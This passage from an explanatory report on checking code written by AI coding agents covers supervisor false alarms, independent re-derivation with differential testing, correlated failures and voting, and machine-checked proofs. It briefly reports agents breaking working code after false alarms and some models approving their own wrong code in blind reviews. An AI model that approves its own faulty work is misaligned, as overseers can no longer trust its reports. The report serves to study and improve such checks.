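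Occasional false alarms barely reduced the number of chains completed. When the supervisor rejected one in ten correct submissions, GPT-5.6 completed 58 of 100 chains and GPT-6 Astra completed 64, compared with 60 and 64 when the supervisor made no mistakes. When it rejected half of the correct submissions, they completed 47 and 53, only slightly more than the 44 and 49 they completed with no supervisor, and about a third of all model calls went to responding to false alarms.

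False alarms did more harm in new conversations. At the lower rate, they led agents to break working code in 4% to 11% of cases, depending on the model. An agent asked to fix correct code seems more likely to damage it when the agent has no memory of writing it.

### Solving the problem again

Re-derivation replaces the question "is this right?" with a fresh attempt at the task. It works in four steps:

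1. Give a new session the user's specification and the required form of the inputs and outputs, but no code, plan or tests from the first attempt.
2. Have it write a complete second solution.
3. Run both programs on the same inputs, including unusual ones, and record every difference. Programmers call this differential testing.
4. Work out from the specification which program is right in each case, and ask the user if the specification doesn't settle it.

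Nobody has to supply expected answers in advance, because each program's output is checked against the other's. In the invoice example, suppose the second program rounds each line. For three items at 1.02 euros, the first program returns 3.05 and the second returns 3.00. The specification requires rounding each line, so the first program is wrong.

The programs always agree on invoices with one line, so a tester who tried only those would never find the mistake. They also agree on any invoice whose prices are all multiples of five cents. If the last digits of the prices are random, the programs differ on 24% of two-line invoices and 32% of three-line ones. A test with ten random three-line invoices would therefore miss the mistake with a probability of 0.68<sup>10</sup>, or about 2%.

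If the second session also misreads the rule and rounds only the total, both programs return 3.05 and agree on every other invoice too. Comparing them on a million inputs would not expose the error, and their perfect agreement would look like strong evidence that the code is correct.

Two programs can give different answers without either being faulty. Among the missile-defence programs that coding agents wrote for Ron and colleagues, some measured the same angle from opposite sides. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification allowed a small tolerance when comparing numbers, and the methods gave different answers in extremely close cases. Such a difference shows that the specification is ambiguous, which may be worth knowing.

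### Why independent programs fail together

People used several programs to check each other long before coding agents existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method would be extremely reliable if the programs failed independently, but in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment they didn't. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

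A theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee explains how this can happen without any communication. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the value expected if failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but here two randomly chosen programs both fail on an average of 0.25%, which is 100 times as many.

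Majority voting can still reduce failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 agent-written programs, 17,296 groups in all. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million inputs, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

These figures fit a simple pattern. If 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs, the share of groups containing at least two of them is

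(153 × 30 + 816) / 17,296 = 0.313,

where 153 is the number of ways to pick two of the 18, 30 is the number of other programs, and 816 is the number of ways to pick three of the 18. Each such group would get all 419 inputs wrong, for an average of 0.313 × 419, or 131. Voting removed the failures peculiar to one program and left the shared ones, most of which came from the mistake about circles described earlier.

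Writing the second program in another language didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The misunderstanding is about what to calculate, so it can easily occur in both Python and Rust.

### Agreement and disagreement

Several code-generation methods produce many candidate programs, compare how they behave, and keep one from the largest group that behaves the same way. One such method, CodeT, ranks candidates by how well they agree with tests that a model also wrote, according to Sion and April. Choosing by agreement improves accuracy when correct programs behave alike and incorrect ones go wrong in different ways, but it fails when the most common reading of the specification is wrong.

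Disagreement between programs is more useful for finding mistakes than a majority vote. If four of five invoice programs round only the total, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, but anyone who investigates why the fifth program's results differ will find the error. In the circle example, if 18 of the 48 programs share the mistake and the first program is one of them, a second program picked at random from the other 47 has a 64% chance (30 in 47) of not having it.

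The comparison would also need enough inputs. The circle mistake shows up on about 419 of a million random inputs, so 200 inputs would reveal it only 8% of the time, while 10,000 would reveal it about 98% of the time. Small programs take little computing power to run, so this is one of the easier parts of the method to get right.

BOBA-Bench gives a rough idea of how often a second attempt by the same model would come out differently. On average, one attempt completed 51% of chains, while at least one of eight attempts completed 71%. This gap depends heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 had similar success rates per attempt (53% and 51%), but at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 64% of chains for GPT-6 Astra and 76% for GLM-5.3. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed the same chains repeatedly more often.

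Repeated failures like these would make re-derivation by the same model less useful. Using a different, equally capable model for the second solution should help. The failures also fit the idea that GPT models accepted so much of their own wrong code in the blind reviews because they misread requests the same way each time. Other explanations are possible, since a chain can also fail for a different reason on each attempt.

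Re-deriving a solution can take as much work as writing the first one, and the second solution has to produce outputs that a program can compare. That is easy for an invoice function and much harder for a change that touches a database, a web page and twenty existing files. A developer can reduce the work by re-deriving only the part where a mistake would matter most. Asking the second session only for the expected results of a few inputs also takes less work, but it leaves most inputs unchecked.

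### Proofs that a machine checks

Differential testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while a formal proof can cover all of them. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author states a property of the program in mathematical language and writes a proof, and a checking program verifies every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were, so authorship bias can't influence the check itself.

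Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that developers have used proof tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but that even experts find the proofs slow to write. The author found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed a person to direct the project.

Some properties, such as the absence of memory errors, are much the same for every program. What an invoice should come to is specific to the shop, and someone has to state it correctly. Let *R* round an amount to the nearest five cents, and let *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> be the prices. The shop requires

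total = *R*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *R*(*p*<sub>*n*</sub>),

whereas the agent's function satisfies

total = *R*(*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

An agent that misread the requirement would write the second formula, which states the wrong property, and validly prove that its function satisfies it.

Models are good at writing formal specifications for small problems, but judging the results is difficult. In an evaluation of Claude Code on the CLEVER benchmark (2026), Claude wrote specifications that were "arguably valid" for 98.8% of problems. The benchmark's scoring, which compares each specification with a reference, also accepted 81.3%. An ordinary project has no reference specification, so a person has to decide whether the specification means what the user wanted.

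That decision can be much easier than reviewing the code. The shop owner doesn't need to follow the proof, or even the formula, to say what three items at 1.02 euros should cost. The first formula gives 3.00 and the second gives 3.05.
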